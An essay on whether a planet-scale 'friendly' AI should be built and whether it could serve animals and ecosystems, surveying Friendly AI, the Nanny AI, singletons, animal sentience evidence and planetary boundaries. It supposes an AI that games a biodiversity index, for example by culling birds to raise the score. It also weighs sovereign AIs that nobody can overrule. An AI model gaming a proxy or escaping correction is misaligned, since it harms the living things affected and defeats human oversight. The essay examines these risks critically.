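# Should a global, friendly artificial intelligence be built, and what would friendliness to non-human beings require?

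## What would a global, friendly artificial intelligence be?

A global, friendly artificial intelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or a tightly coordinated set of systems, whose decisions would affect the whole planet and whose goals would reliably make those decisions good for the beings it serves. The idea combines two lines of thought that developed separately. Since about 2001, a small circle of AI theorists has worked on how a very powerful machine could act well towards humankind. Environmental thinkers have asked for longer whether the Earth works as a single system, and whether anyone could or should look after it as one. Building a global AI that benefited whales and wetlands as well as people would involve the unsolved problems of both traditions.

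### Friendly AI and its neighbours

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was writing about AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and he wanted them to take "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions". Here "non-human-harming" means "not harming humans", and the definition mentions no other creature. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, more plainly defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

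Yudkowsky used "friendly" to describe how an AI behaves, and did not assume that it would need anything like the human instinct for friendship. He thought the same AI should be a friendly traffic controller if people ask it to run a city's traffic, and a friendly "operating system" for the solar system if they ask for that. What counts as friendly also depends on the facts. In his example, a planet's politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces them, so a friendly controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Facts alone often can't settle disputes about animals and ecosystems. Someone who wants fewer suffering deer and someone who wants a healthy forest may agree on every fact about wolves and still want different things.

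Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to treat its goals as hypotheses about friendliness rather than as a finished definition, and to treat what its programmers tell it as evidence of what friendliness is. This makes it easier for the programmers to keep correcting the machine, but it also means that everything the machine learns about friendliness comes through human beings.

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, separated Friendliness, the objective people want the machine to pursue, from the engineering problem of making a self-improving machine keep that objective while it rewrites itself. His example of failure is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The beneficiary is again humankind, whose "coherent extrapolated volition" he proposed as the objective. This is roughly what humans would agree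 in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

Researchers today more often speak of alignment than of friendliness. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its makers intend. The two ideas overlap but differ. If a fishing company wants to land as many tonnes of cod as it can, an AI that pursues exactly this goal is well aligned with the company but not friendly to the cod, and in the long run it may not be friendly to the company either.

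A global AI has to make or shape decisions on the scale of the planet, but it need not be a superintelligence or a singleton. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that such a mind "may become unstoppably powerful" through its intellect and the technologies it could develop, and concluded that its designers must give it human-friendly motivations. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton without any AI, and a superintelligence could in principle be under someone else's control.

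### Adviser, manager, sovereign

People who argue about a global AI often have very different machines in mind, and the main difference is who makes the final decisions. Suppose, for example, that several countries fish the same cod stock, which has fallen to a tenth of its former size, and every fleet keeps fishing because the others do.

An AI adviser could analyse catch reports, sonar surveys and sea temperatures, and recommend that fisheries ministers close the spawning grounds and halve the quota. The ministers would still make the decision, and they might ignore the advice, as ministers have often ignored human fisheries scientists.

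An AI manager sets the fishing quota itself. It revokes licences, redirects patrol vessels and closes a stretch of sea on the morning young fish gather there. The ministers no longer make each decision, but they can reverse any order or switch the system off.

An AI sovereign gives the same orders, and no minister, court or navy can reverse them.

All three systems might settle on the same quota, and when things go well an observer could not tell the manager from the sovereign. They differ in what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose it has misjudged how fast cod breed. If it is an adviser, people who fish for a living can argue against its advice before the mistake does any damage. A manager's mistake may lead to a lost season. A sovereign's mistake lasts until the sovereign notices it, so friendliness has to be much more exact for a sovereign than for an adviser.

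The borders between adviser, manager and sovereign are not sharp. An adviser whom ministers always obey effectively manages the fishery, and a manager is becoming a sovereign if nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to overrule it. A sovereign AI with power over the whole planet would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

### Five proposals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has given the most detailed sketch of a machine that would be in charge. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagined an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge robot force. Its task would be to delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI outruns human foresight, while people work out what kind of Singularity they want. Its goals would include strong inhibitions against altering those goals, against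 quickly raising its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods, block any technology that threatened its other goals, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Under the clause about a majority, the machine itself estimates what most people would oppose, so no human holds the veto that would make the Nanny a manager. People who think it has misread its goals can only make suggestions, which it has a mandate to consider with an open mind. Goertzel acknowledged this. To the objection that somebody might discover a fatal flaw once the Nanny was running and nobody could undo the mistake, his entire reply was "Oops." The Nanny is therefore between a manager and a sovereign, but rather nearer to a sovereign,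 and because it would suppress its rivals, it would be a singleton for as long as it lasted. That might be longer than two centuries, because in a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

Goertzel thought a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than Yudkowsky's machine, since it would not have to keep its goals intact through radical self-improvement. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Their reply has force, because a machine with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots could do great harm through a badly specified goal even if it never became more intelligent. Goertzel's list of goals does not mention non-human beings.

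Topher McDougal, who teaches economic development and peacebuilding at the University of San Diego, describes a planetary mind that nobody designs as a whole. In *Could a planet really develop a brain?*, an excerpt from his book *Gaia Wakes*, McDougal (2025) calls it Gaiacephalos, after James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth's environmental systems as something like one organism. He means a literal brain, made of chips, fibre-optic cables and data stores, that grows out of corporations and the governments that regulate them.

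McDougal argues by analogy with four earlier jumps in the complexity of life: prokaryotes (simple cells), eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus), many-celled organisms with brains, and centralised states. Each time, he says, successful units began by preying on others and moved towards mutual dependence as prey grew scarce. The resulting collectives were unwieldy, and those that developed a central way of processing information did best. By this analogy, a global economy that is using up its planet would be due to develop one too. Four cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence that a fifth will follow, and McDougal himself writes that he cannot even call the outcome statistically probable.

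If Gaiacephalos did emerge, humans would find themselves "subordinate to and conditioned by a higher intelligence with higher purposes". It would therefore be a sovereign, though its decisions would come out of conflict and compromise among its parts. It would have no designer, so no one would have chosen its goals. McDougal hopes it would coordinate the planet's ecological functions, but he himself raises the possibility that it would be a tyrant.

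Lovelock had described a related future in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings far more intelligent than humans to develop out of AI and become the leading form of life on Earth. Overheating would threaten them too, so they would have their own reason to keep the planet cool and preserve the living systems that help to cool it. These beings would be sovereign over humans, and their good treatment of the biosphere would rest on a shared interest in temperature. That interest is narrower than friendliness because it protects forests and plankton as parts of a cooling system, but does not protect a creature that plays no part in it.

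A proposal by Marcin Korecki, a researcher at TU Delft, involves much less power. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki, 2024) defines the biosphere as all life on Earth, co-dependent and co-evolving, and uses the name Biospheric AI for any AI designed to follow a "biospheric ethics". Under this ethics, AI should at minimum not harm the biosphere. Korecki bases this rule partly on human interests, arguing that harm to the biosphere harms humans.

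The answer then depends on what counts as harm. Korecki does not count death in itself, because predation and decay are part of the biosphere's cycles. For him, harm occurs when something breaks those cycles or destroys living systems beyond their ability to regenerate. He defines it more formally as a significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming", and more simply as a fall in the number of living beings that its systems can support. These two definitions may conflict. A lake choked with algae from fertiliser runoff may hold more living things than it did when it was clear, but have fewer future possibilities.

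Korecki keeps the rule negative because he thinks people can tell more easily what damages the biosphere than what makes it flourish. For the same reason, he warns against using AI to optimise the biosphere: a system that raised one species' survival rate could lower another's and upset a balance that nobody had understood. He would have AI study nature instead, for instance by helping to decode sperm whale calls, and he suggests that language models could act as spokespersons for animals and ecosystems in legal disputes. These are advisory roles, but he also floats a stranger idea, an embodied AI that would depend on particular biospheric cycles to function and decompose at the end of its life, so that it would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere. He leaves open how much power it would have.

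*Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents Planet-Centered AI as "a design philosophy and research agenda" rather than a machine. María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, is concerned with "wicked" problems, in which people dispute the aim, every intervention changes the system, and trial and error is unsafe. AI methods that optimise a narrow target can backfire on such problems. She cites estimates that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average, but that autonomous electric vehicles may cause about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas emissions than ordinary electric ones over the full life cycle, once people travel more and builders expand the infrastructure.

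Under Pérez-Ortiz's remedy, developers would map the system before building anything, state how the model's output is supposed to change decisions, compare it with using no AI, and set in advance the conditions for withdrawing it. The AI would explore possible futures for people to deliberate about, without reducing them to one forecast or acting on its own. This would make it an adviser, or at most a manager where a deployed system does act, because of the provision for withdrawal. Pérez-Ortiz distinguishes this approach from AI safety, which she says concerns whether a system pursues its intended objectives and stays controllable. Many perfectly obedient machines could together still harm the planet if the people instructing them had not considered it as a whole.

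None of the five proposals describes a machine with planetary power that its designers have given the aim of serving the good of animals and ecosystems. Korecki and Pérez-Ortiz focus on the living world but ask for little power. Goertzel asks for enormous power but includes only human benefits in the machine's goals. McDougal and Lovelock describe machines with enormous power over the living world, but no human sets their goals. Anyone who wanted to combine planetary power with the aim of serving animals and ecosystems would first have to specify whose good the machine should serve.

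### Who counts, and Baum's three questions

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Philosophers have given four main accounts of what counts in this way, and they differ fairly clearly in what they imply about the cod fishery.

Anthropocentrism is the view that only humans count. An AI with this view would rebuild the cod stock for food, wages and people's enjoyment of a living sea. Sentientism extends concern to every being with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If fish have that capacity, the way a trawler kills them matters, and a larger catch in ten years would not be an unqualified success. Biocentrism includes all living things, so kelp and plankton count along with the fish, whether or not they feel anything. Ecocentrism holds that wholes such as species and ecosystems count for their own sake. An ecocentrist could accept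 the deaths of many individual cod if the population and its food web recovered, but would grieve for the last cod because the species died with it.

AI ethics usually starts from anthropocentrism. Pérez-Ortiz cites studies finding that only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write more broadly of ensuring that machines do not harm "humans and other morally relevant beings". The phrase can include animals but doesn't specify which, so a designer would still have to decide.

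Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that plans to have an AI follow the values of society, including coherent extrapolated volition, have a weak ethical basis because society has no single aggregate view for an AI to follow (Baum, 2020). Somebody has to construct one, so these plans are less neutral than they appear. Constructing it requires three sets of decisions: standing (whose ethical views the AI includes), measurement (how it identifies those views), and aggregation (how it combines them into a single view that can guide its behaviour).

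For humans, these decisions are hard but familiar, since every election involves something like them. We have to decide whether children should have a say, whether a survey captures what people really value, and how to weigh a minority with strong preferences against a lukewarm majority. All three decisions change for the cod. Baum's question of standing is about beings who hold ethical views, but a cod holds none, so the calculation would have to use its interests as somebody else understands them. Measurement can't rely on asking the cod. Aggregation has to weigh a fish's interest in not suffocating on a deck against a deckhand's interest in his wages, without a common unit.

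In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) raised the practical worry that if an AI takes its values from an aggregate of society's values, people can manipulate that aggregate to bias the AI. Animals seem especially vulnerable to this because, unlike humans, they can't protest if someone misreports their interests.

### How near present AI comes

Goertzel guessed in 2011 that people could have an AI Nanny in "a couple decades" if they really applied themselves, and fifteen years have now passed. In 2026, Pérez-Ortiz describes AI as unevenly suited to looking after a planet. AI methods suit a wind farm, where the operator wants the most energy from a fixed set of turbines and can measure the result directly. They suit conservation much less well, because people disagree about the aim, and monitoring itself changes how they use land and enforce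 the rules. Environmental AI relies heavily on satellite images, while researchers have done far less on soil health and interactions between species, which are harder to observe. Pérez-Ortiz also cites a review of 792 articles on AI and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, very few of which combined advanced AI with deep expertise in sustainability. She does not claim that AI could fully model or control planetary systems. Some of these gaps may close quickly as AI systems get better at reasoning, and nothing in her evidence rules that out. But better reasoning does not by itself supply soil measurements that nobody has taken, or settle how to weigh cod against a fishing town. However well it reasoned, an AI could close a fishery only if governments gave it the authority.

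## Which non-human beings can be benefited, and can an ecosystem?

To benefit something is to make things go better for it. Oiling a trawler's engine benefits the skipper but not the trawler, which has no good of its own. Before an AI could be friendly to non-human beings, its designers would have to decide which of them can be benefited or harmed. People disagree about shrimps because nobody knows for certain whether a shrimp feels anything. Most people agree that a pine tree feels nothing, but they disagree about whether it can still be benefited. It is hard to say even what doing well would mean for a lake.

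### From sentience to interests

Most arguments for including animals start from sentience. Peter Singer gave the best-known version in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad to it.
2. A being with such experiences has an interest in having the good ones and avoiding the bad ones.
3. Interests count morally, and similar interests count equally, whatever species their owner belongs to.
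4. Some non-human animals are sentient.
5. So some non-human animals have interests that count morally.

It takes little argument to show that a being with feelings also has interests. If a burn feels bad to a pig, the pig is better off without the burn, even if it has no concept of being better off.

The claim that species makes no difference is more controversial. Kant held that only rational beings are ends in themselves, and that we should treat dogs kindly because people who are cruel to dogs become cruel to people. Philosophers who see morality as a kind of contract often reach a similar result, since a dog can't make or keep an agreement. Singer and those who agree with him reply that babies can't reason about duties or keep agreements either, but someone who hurts a baby wrongs the baby and not just its parents. A Kantian can answer that babies belong to a species whose members normally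 become rational, but then has to explain why belonging to a group should matter more than what an individual can suffer, which is hard to do without assuming the conclusion.

Equal consideration does not mean that all lives have equal value. A hen has no interest in voting, and whether she suffers more or less than a human from the same injury is a question about moral weights.

Singer's argument, if it works, shows only that sentience is enough to make a being a moral patient. Sentientists also claim that sentience is necessary. Biocentrists, who want to include plants, can reject that claim and still accept everything in Singer's argument.

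### Which animals are sentient?

On 19 April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University. The signatories found strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*, 2024). They added that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

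A realistic possibility can be well below an even chance, and the signatories gave no number. They also wrote about consciousness in general, while Singer's argument needs sentience in the sense of having experiences that feel good or bad. A creature could in principle see colours without ever enjoying or minding anything. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that scientists at the launch argued, at times heatedly, about the state of the evidence and whether it was wise to issue such a statement at all.

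In *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a rule for animal protection law that doesn't require proof of sentience, since such proof is unlikely ever to come. Under this rule, lawmakers would treat the evidence as sufficient for a whole order of animals once sound experiments had found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of that order. Otherwise, biologists would have to test tens of thousands of species one at a time, and most of the animals would never be protected.

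In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help them design precautions. He thinks the precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate.

The case for precaution is that wrongly treating an animal as unfeeling can do much more harm than wrongly treating it as sentient. A fishery that stuns crabs that feel nothing wastes the money it spends on stunning, while one that boils sentient crabs alive causes a great deal of agony to save a little money. Critics can reply that if weak evidence of sentience is enough to justify precautions, so many animals will qualify that the precautions become expensive. Birch's appeal to proportion is meant to address this,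 but it leaves people to decide largely for themselves which precautions are proportionate.

Birch and his colleagues applied this kind of thinking to octopuses, crabs and their relatives in a review for the British government. They assessed over 300 scientific studies against physiological, cognitive and behavioural criteria for pain, according to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*. Parliament then recognised both groups as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

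In the experiments on crustaceans, researchers try to distinguish pain from reflex. Most animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage and can trigger a withdrawal without the brain deciding anything. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a 2025 review, points out that feelings are unlikely to play a part in such a reflex. Researchers therefore look for responses that change with the animal's other needs. *Assessing the Welfare of Spiny Lobsters and True Lobsters in Aquaria* describes experiments by the biologist Robert Elwood in which hermit crabs received small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a poor shell than a good one, whereas a fixed reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell. Crustaceans also groom an injured part for a long time, which a quick withdrawal reflex does not explain.

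Other results fit less well. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, also from 2025, reports no evidence that crustaceans respond to cold or to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. Morphine makes them behave oddly but does not seem to relieve pain. The review concludes that each consistent experiment makes pain more likely, but that we will probably never know for certain.

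Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found a similar trade-off in insects, in *Motivational Trade-offs and Modulation of Nociception in Bumblebees* (2022). They let bees choose between cool feeders and feeders heated to 55°C, and marked the two with different colours. When both held equally sweet sugar water, the bees avoided the hot ones. The weaker the sugar water in the cool feeders, the more often the bees fed from the hot ones. The bees used the colours to choose, so they probably weighed heat against sugar in their brains.

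This evidence shows that crabs and bees weigh harm against other things, but an engineer could build a robot that did the same. In 2022, the biologists Georgia Mason and J. Michelle Lavery raised a version of this objection, arguing that subjects that researchers presume feel nothing, such as the hind limbs of animals whose spinal cords have been cut, would also pass several of the usual tests for pain. The objection weakens any single test, but it is less damaging when many tests point the same way in an animal with a brain that brings the information together, as they do in crabs and, to a lesser extent, bees.

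A global AI could clearly benefit mammals and birds, and any reasonably cautious view would also count fish, octopuses and crabs. Insects are the hard case, partly because there are so many of them. If an AI had to consider every insect, it would have to weigh the effects on an enormous number of possible moral patients in almost any decision about pesticides, ploughing or street lighting.

### Living things that feel nothing

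Some people don't think the insect question depends on pain. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a 2026 review, mentions animal welfare scientists who look at biological functioning, meaning whether an animal's body works and can cope with its surroundings. It also mentions the Jain principle of *ahimsa*, non-violence towards every living being.

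Paul Taylor, an American philosopher, gave this idea its most careful secular form in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He called every organism a "teleological centre of life". An oak's roots, leaves and bark all work towards keeping the oak alive, growing and reproducing. The oak therefore has a good of its own, and we can say that drought is bad for it even if nobody wants its shade or timber and it doesn't feel thirsty.

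Taylor saw that this was not yet a moral conclusion, since a person could agree that drought is bad for oaks and not care. To get from an organism's good to our duty to respect the organism, he relied on what he called the biocentric outlook, which holds that humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species, that all species depend on one another, that each organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that humans are not inherently superior. He thought that a well-informed person who held these beliefs would find it arbitrary to respect only humans, though he did not think anyone could deduce respect for oaks from them.

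One objection is that machines have goals too. A guided missile adjusts its course towards a target, but we don't owe it anything. Taylor replied that a missile gets its goal from the people who built it, whereas nobody gave an oak its goal. This answers the objection, but sentientists have a deeper one, which is that an oak has no point of view from which its death could be a loss. "Good for the oak" would then mean something like "helps the oak to do what oaks do", and it is unclear why this should give anybody a moral reason to help it.

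I don't think either side can refute the other, since they disagree about whether something can be good for a being that has no point of view. But the practical difference is large. Bacteria are organisms, and taking an antibiotic kills a vast number of them. Taylor allowed people to defend themselves against organisms that threaten their life or health, but an AI that took biocentrism literally would need a justification of this kind every time a cook boiled water.

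### Does a forest have a good of its own?

Taylor's argument covers only individual organisms. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester and wildlife ecologist Aldo Leopold had observed that people gradually widened the community they felt obligations to. He proposed widening it again to include soils, waters, plants and animals, which he collectively called "the land". He wrote that an action is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic ...".

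Leopold's land ethic captures an intuition that the other views miss. If one disease kills a thousand oaks of a common species and another kills the last thousand of a rare one, the individual trees lose the same amount, but most people think the second loss is worse. A forest also outlives its trees, so it seems natural to treat it as something that can thrive or decline. Korecki explicitly compares the biosphere to a body, with humans related to it as cells are to an organ, or organs to an organism. If this were literally true, someone could harm a biosphere in much the same way as they could harm a dog.

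The philosopher Harley Cahen argued in *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988) that an ecosystem cannot be benefited. He was willing to grant that plants have interests because they have goals, but he distinguished goals from by-products. An oak grows roots towards water because doing so helped earlier oaks to survive, so getting water is what the roots are for. A forest may hold its soil in place for centuries, but each tree grows roots for its own sake, and the stable soil is a by-product. The biologist George Williams had drawn the same distinction with deer. Natural selection can produce a herd of fast deer, and the herd will then move fast, but its speed is not an adaptation of the herd. If ecosystems have only by-products, Cahen concluded, they have no goals, and so no interests that anyone could serve.

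Those who think an ecosystem can be benefited can look for natural selection acting on whole ecosystems. William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias showed in *Artificial Ecosystem Selection* (2000) that whole ecosystems can respond to selection in the laboratory. They grew plants in pots of soil, then started one new line with soil from the pots with the largest plants and another with soil from the pots with the smallest. After many repetitions, the two lines differed in how well plants grew in them. But the experimenters did the selecting, and forests and lakes rarely compete and reproduce as units. The biosphere never does, which is why Richard Dawkins rejected the idea that evolution could have shaped the Earth to regulate itself.

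An ecocentrist has a better reply: accept Cahen's point but deny that it matters. People value cathedrals and languages without supposing that either has interests, and a forest could be worth protecting for its own sake in the same way. On this view, an AI could still have a duty to protect forests, but fulfilling it would not be friendliness to the forests, because they have no interests to serve.

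### Four candidates for an ecosystem's good

Designers who wanted an AI to protect ecosystems would still have to tell it what counts as a good condition for an ecosystem. AI researchers have begun to state this aim without defining it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing", but the ingredients of flourishing they list include life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, which an ecosystem such as a bog does not have.

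Ecologists offer more usable ideas, and two examples help to test them. The longleaf pine forests of the south-eastern United States need frequent fires, which kill young oaks and other hardwoods and let in the light that a rich layer of grasses and flowers depends on. When people put out every fire, the hardwoods shade out most of that layer. The other example is a shallow, clear lake with plants on its bed. Rain washes fertiliser into it from surrounding farms, and algae multiply and turn the water green. The plants below die for lack of light, and bacteria that feed on the dead matter use up oxygen that fish need.

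Biodiversity is the obvious candidate. It gives the expected result for the lake, at least once the plants and fish start to disappear. In the forest, the result depends on what the AI counts and when. After people stopped the fires, the number of tree species might rise for some years as hardwoods moved in, while the number of ground plant species fell.

The choice of formula matters as well. Ecologists often use the Shannon index, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each species' share of all individuals. H rises when there are more species and when their numbers are more equal. Suppose an island has 1,000 birds of four native species, in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first species contributes 0.7 × 0.357 ≈ 0.25 and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.23, so H ≈ 0.94.

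Suppose an AI is told to raise H. It brings in four foreign species and manages the island until all eight have equal shares. H becomes ln 8 ≈ 2.08, more than double its starting value. If the island still supports 1,000 birds, the number of native birds has fallen from 1,000 to 500. The most common native species has fallen from 700 to 125, while the three rarer ones have gained 25 birds each. If the foreign species instead replaced all four natives in equal numbers, H would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which is still well above where it started, even if the natives had lived nowhere else and were now extinct.

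This is a proxy failure. The index was a fair sign of an ecologically rich island until a system began to optimise it. Counting only native species does not fix the problem. The AI could then shoot 600 of the 700 common birds, leaving 100 of each species, and raise H from 0.94 to 1.39. An ecologist would not recommend this, because she uses H alongside everything else she knows about the island. The designers would have to build that knowledge into the AI's goal.

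**Integrity** means roughly that an ecosystem still has the species and processes it would have without heavy human disturbance. An AI with this goal would restore the fires, stop the fertiliser and remove the foreign birds. But the goal needs a reference state, which somebody has to choose. People lit many of the fires in the longleaf forests for thousands of years before European settlement, so the forest that conservationists want back may never have been free of human influence. Some lakes are naturally green, so clear water isn't always the right reference state either.

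Integrity is also hard to measure across the whole planet. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) uses a computer model of the world's vegetation to map two proposed measures for every year since 1600. The first is the share of plant growth that humans take through harvests and land conversion. The second, EcoRisk, tracks ecological disruption. By these measures, over half of the world's land area has suffered critical losses. The first measure would miss the change in the longleaf forest, because people who only put out fires harvest almost nothing. EcoRisk might do better, but the map's cells are half a degree wide, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and a forest or lake can change completely inside one.

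*Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives a finer rule, that at least 10 to 25 per cent of each square kilometre of farmland must be natural or semi-natural habitat to support functions such as pollination and pest control. It reports that between 33 and 60 per cent of agricultural land falls short. A farmer can follow this rule, and an AI could check compliance from the air. But the rule protects habitat such as hedgerows for its usefulness to farming, which is only part of what Leopold meant by integrity.

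**Resilience** is the ability to absorb a disturbance and recover. This standard suits the forest, where frequent light fires burn off the fuel that would feed a disastrous one, but it fails for the lake. Once the water has turned green, phosphorus stored in the mud keeps feeding the algae, and without plants to hold the mud down, waves and fish stir it up. The lake can stay green for years after the farmers have cut their fertiliser. The green lake is therefore resilient, and an AI that valued resilience for its own sake would have a reason to defend it. Resilience is worth having only when the state it preserves is worth keeping for some other reason.

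Korecki's account of harm handles fire well. Fire is one of the forest's own cycles, so on this account putting out every fire harms the forest. The number of living beings supported is the weaker of his two measures for the lake, because most of those beings are microbes, which may thrive in green water.

The idea of future possibilities works better here because turning a clear lake green is much easier than turning it back, so the clear lake has more futures within reach. But an AI would need a way to count futures, and the count depends on how finely it divides them and how far ahead it looks. It would also need a way to tell which futures matter. A lake that could still become a toxic pond has one more possibility than a lake that could not, and that is not an advantage. Bringing foreign birds to the island opens new futures as well as closing old ones.

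None of the four candidates works without a further judgement. When people say that fertiliser harms a lake, they usually mean that it harms the plants, the fish and the swimmers, or destroys something they think worth keeping. This supports Cahen. It also suggests that designers could sensibly give an AI reference states that people have chosen place by place and can revise, rather than a single score to maximise.

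### Planetary boundaries as a target

Planetary boundaries might seem to offer a ready-made alternative at the scale of a global AI. Scientists introduced the framework in 2009. It identifies nine processes that regulate the stability of the Earth and sets limits for them, using 13 measurements. Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Health Check 2025*, gave these values:

| Process | Measurement | Limit | 2025 value |
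|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 423 ppm |
| | Extra heating caused by humans | 1 W/m² | 2.97 W/m² |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | 100–1,000 |
| | Human share of pre-industrial plant growth | 10% | 30% |
| Land use | Forest left, as a share of the original | at least 75% | 59% |
| Freshwater | Land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 22.6% |
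| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 22% |
| Nutrients | Mined phosphorus put on cropland per year | 6.2 million tonnes | 18.2 million tonnes |
| | Nitrogen fixed for farming per year | 62 million tonnes | 165 million tonnes |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface water | at least 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | above the limit |
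| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Ozone | Ozone in the stratosphere | at least 277 DU | 285.7 DU |

The latest edition, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026), appeared on 21 September 2026. Humans are still over the limit for seven of the nine processes, all except aerosols and ozone. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, all seven breaches are getting worse, and climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrients and novel entities are in the high-risk zone. The Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* puts carbon dioxide at 426 ppm and says humans use about a quarter of potential plant growth on land. This doesn't show that people are taking less than before, because the earlier figure of 30 per cent was a share of pre-industrial growth.

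As a target for an AI, the boundaries have an advantage over the Shannon index because they are limits. A system that maximises H always has a reason to push further, whereas one that has to bring carbon dioxide down to 350 ppm has no reason to go on to 200. This reduces the danger of proxy failure but doesn't remove it. An AI required to increase forest cover might plant a single fast-growing foreign species over an enormous area, and the measured figure would improve if satellites registered the plantation as forest.

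Global figures can also hide what happens in a particular place. Aerosols are within the global limit but over the proposed regional limit in South Asia, where they may affect the monsoon. The limits are also rough. The estimate of the extinction rate spans a factor of ten, so an AI could halve extinctions and be unable to tell from this figure. Seven processes are already past their limits, and the limits don't settle which the AI should bring back first or who should bear the burden.

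The framework's most important limitation is that its designers built it around human needs. Sakschewski and colleagues define the safe operating space as the conditions in which humanity can live and prosper in the long term. Their reference is the Holocene, the stable period of roughly the last 12,000 years in which people developed farming and cities. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* (2021) explicitly bases the case for avoiding tipping points on "the self-interest of humanity". That is a sound reason, and many other species would benefit from the same stability, but it does not make the Holocene the best state for every creature. Musk oxen, for example, had far more room in the last ice age.

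The table leaves out individual animals. If farmers gave every caged hen on Earth a perch, a nest and room to spread her wings, but kept the same barns and feed, billions of animals would be better off and none of the 13 measurements would necessarily change. An AI could also bring all nine processes back within their limits while leaving the hens in their cages.

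## What if the good of animals and the good of ecosystems conflict?

Helping animals and protecting ecosystems are often separate tasks, but they sometimes conflict. When deer multiply in a wood that has lost its wolves, they eat seedlings and flowers on the forest floor, and the wood may recover only if people remove some of them. An AI told to be "friendly to nature" would need to know whether that meant being friendly to the deer or to the wood.

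### The land ethic against animal liberation

In 1980 the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* that Singer's animal liberation and Leopold's land ethic place moral value in different things. Animal liberation places it in individuals, as traditional ethics does, and the two disagree only about which individuals have it. The land ethic places it in the biotic community and values each member for what it does for that community. Callicott therefore rejected the view, still held by many philosophers, that animal liberation was a branch of environmental ethics and a first step in widening moral concern that might later reach plants and rivers.

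The two approaches therefore require opposite actions. Callicott wrote that where there are too many white-tailed deer, killing one "might actually be a moral requirement". In his view, honey bees would have a greater claim on us than rabbits because they matter more to ecosystems, even though rabbits feel more. In another of his examples, a kind farmer lets his dairy cows into a shady wood on a steep slope above a trout stream. The cows are more comfortable there, but they ruin the plants, the soil and the stream.

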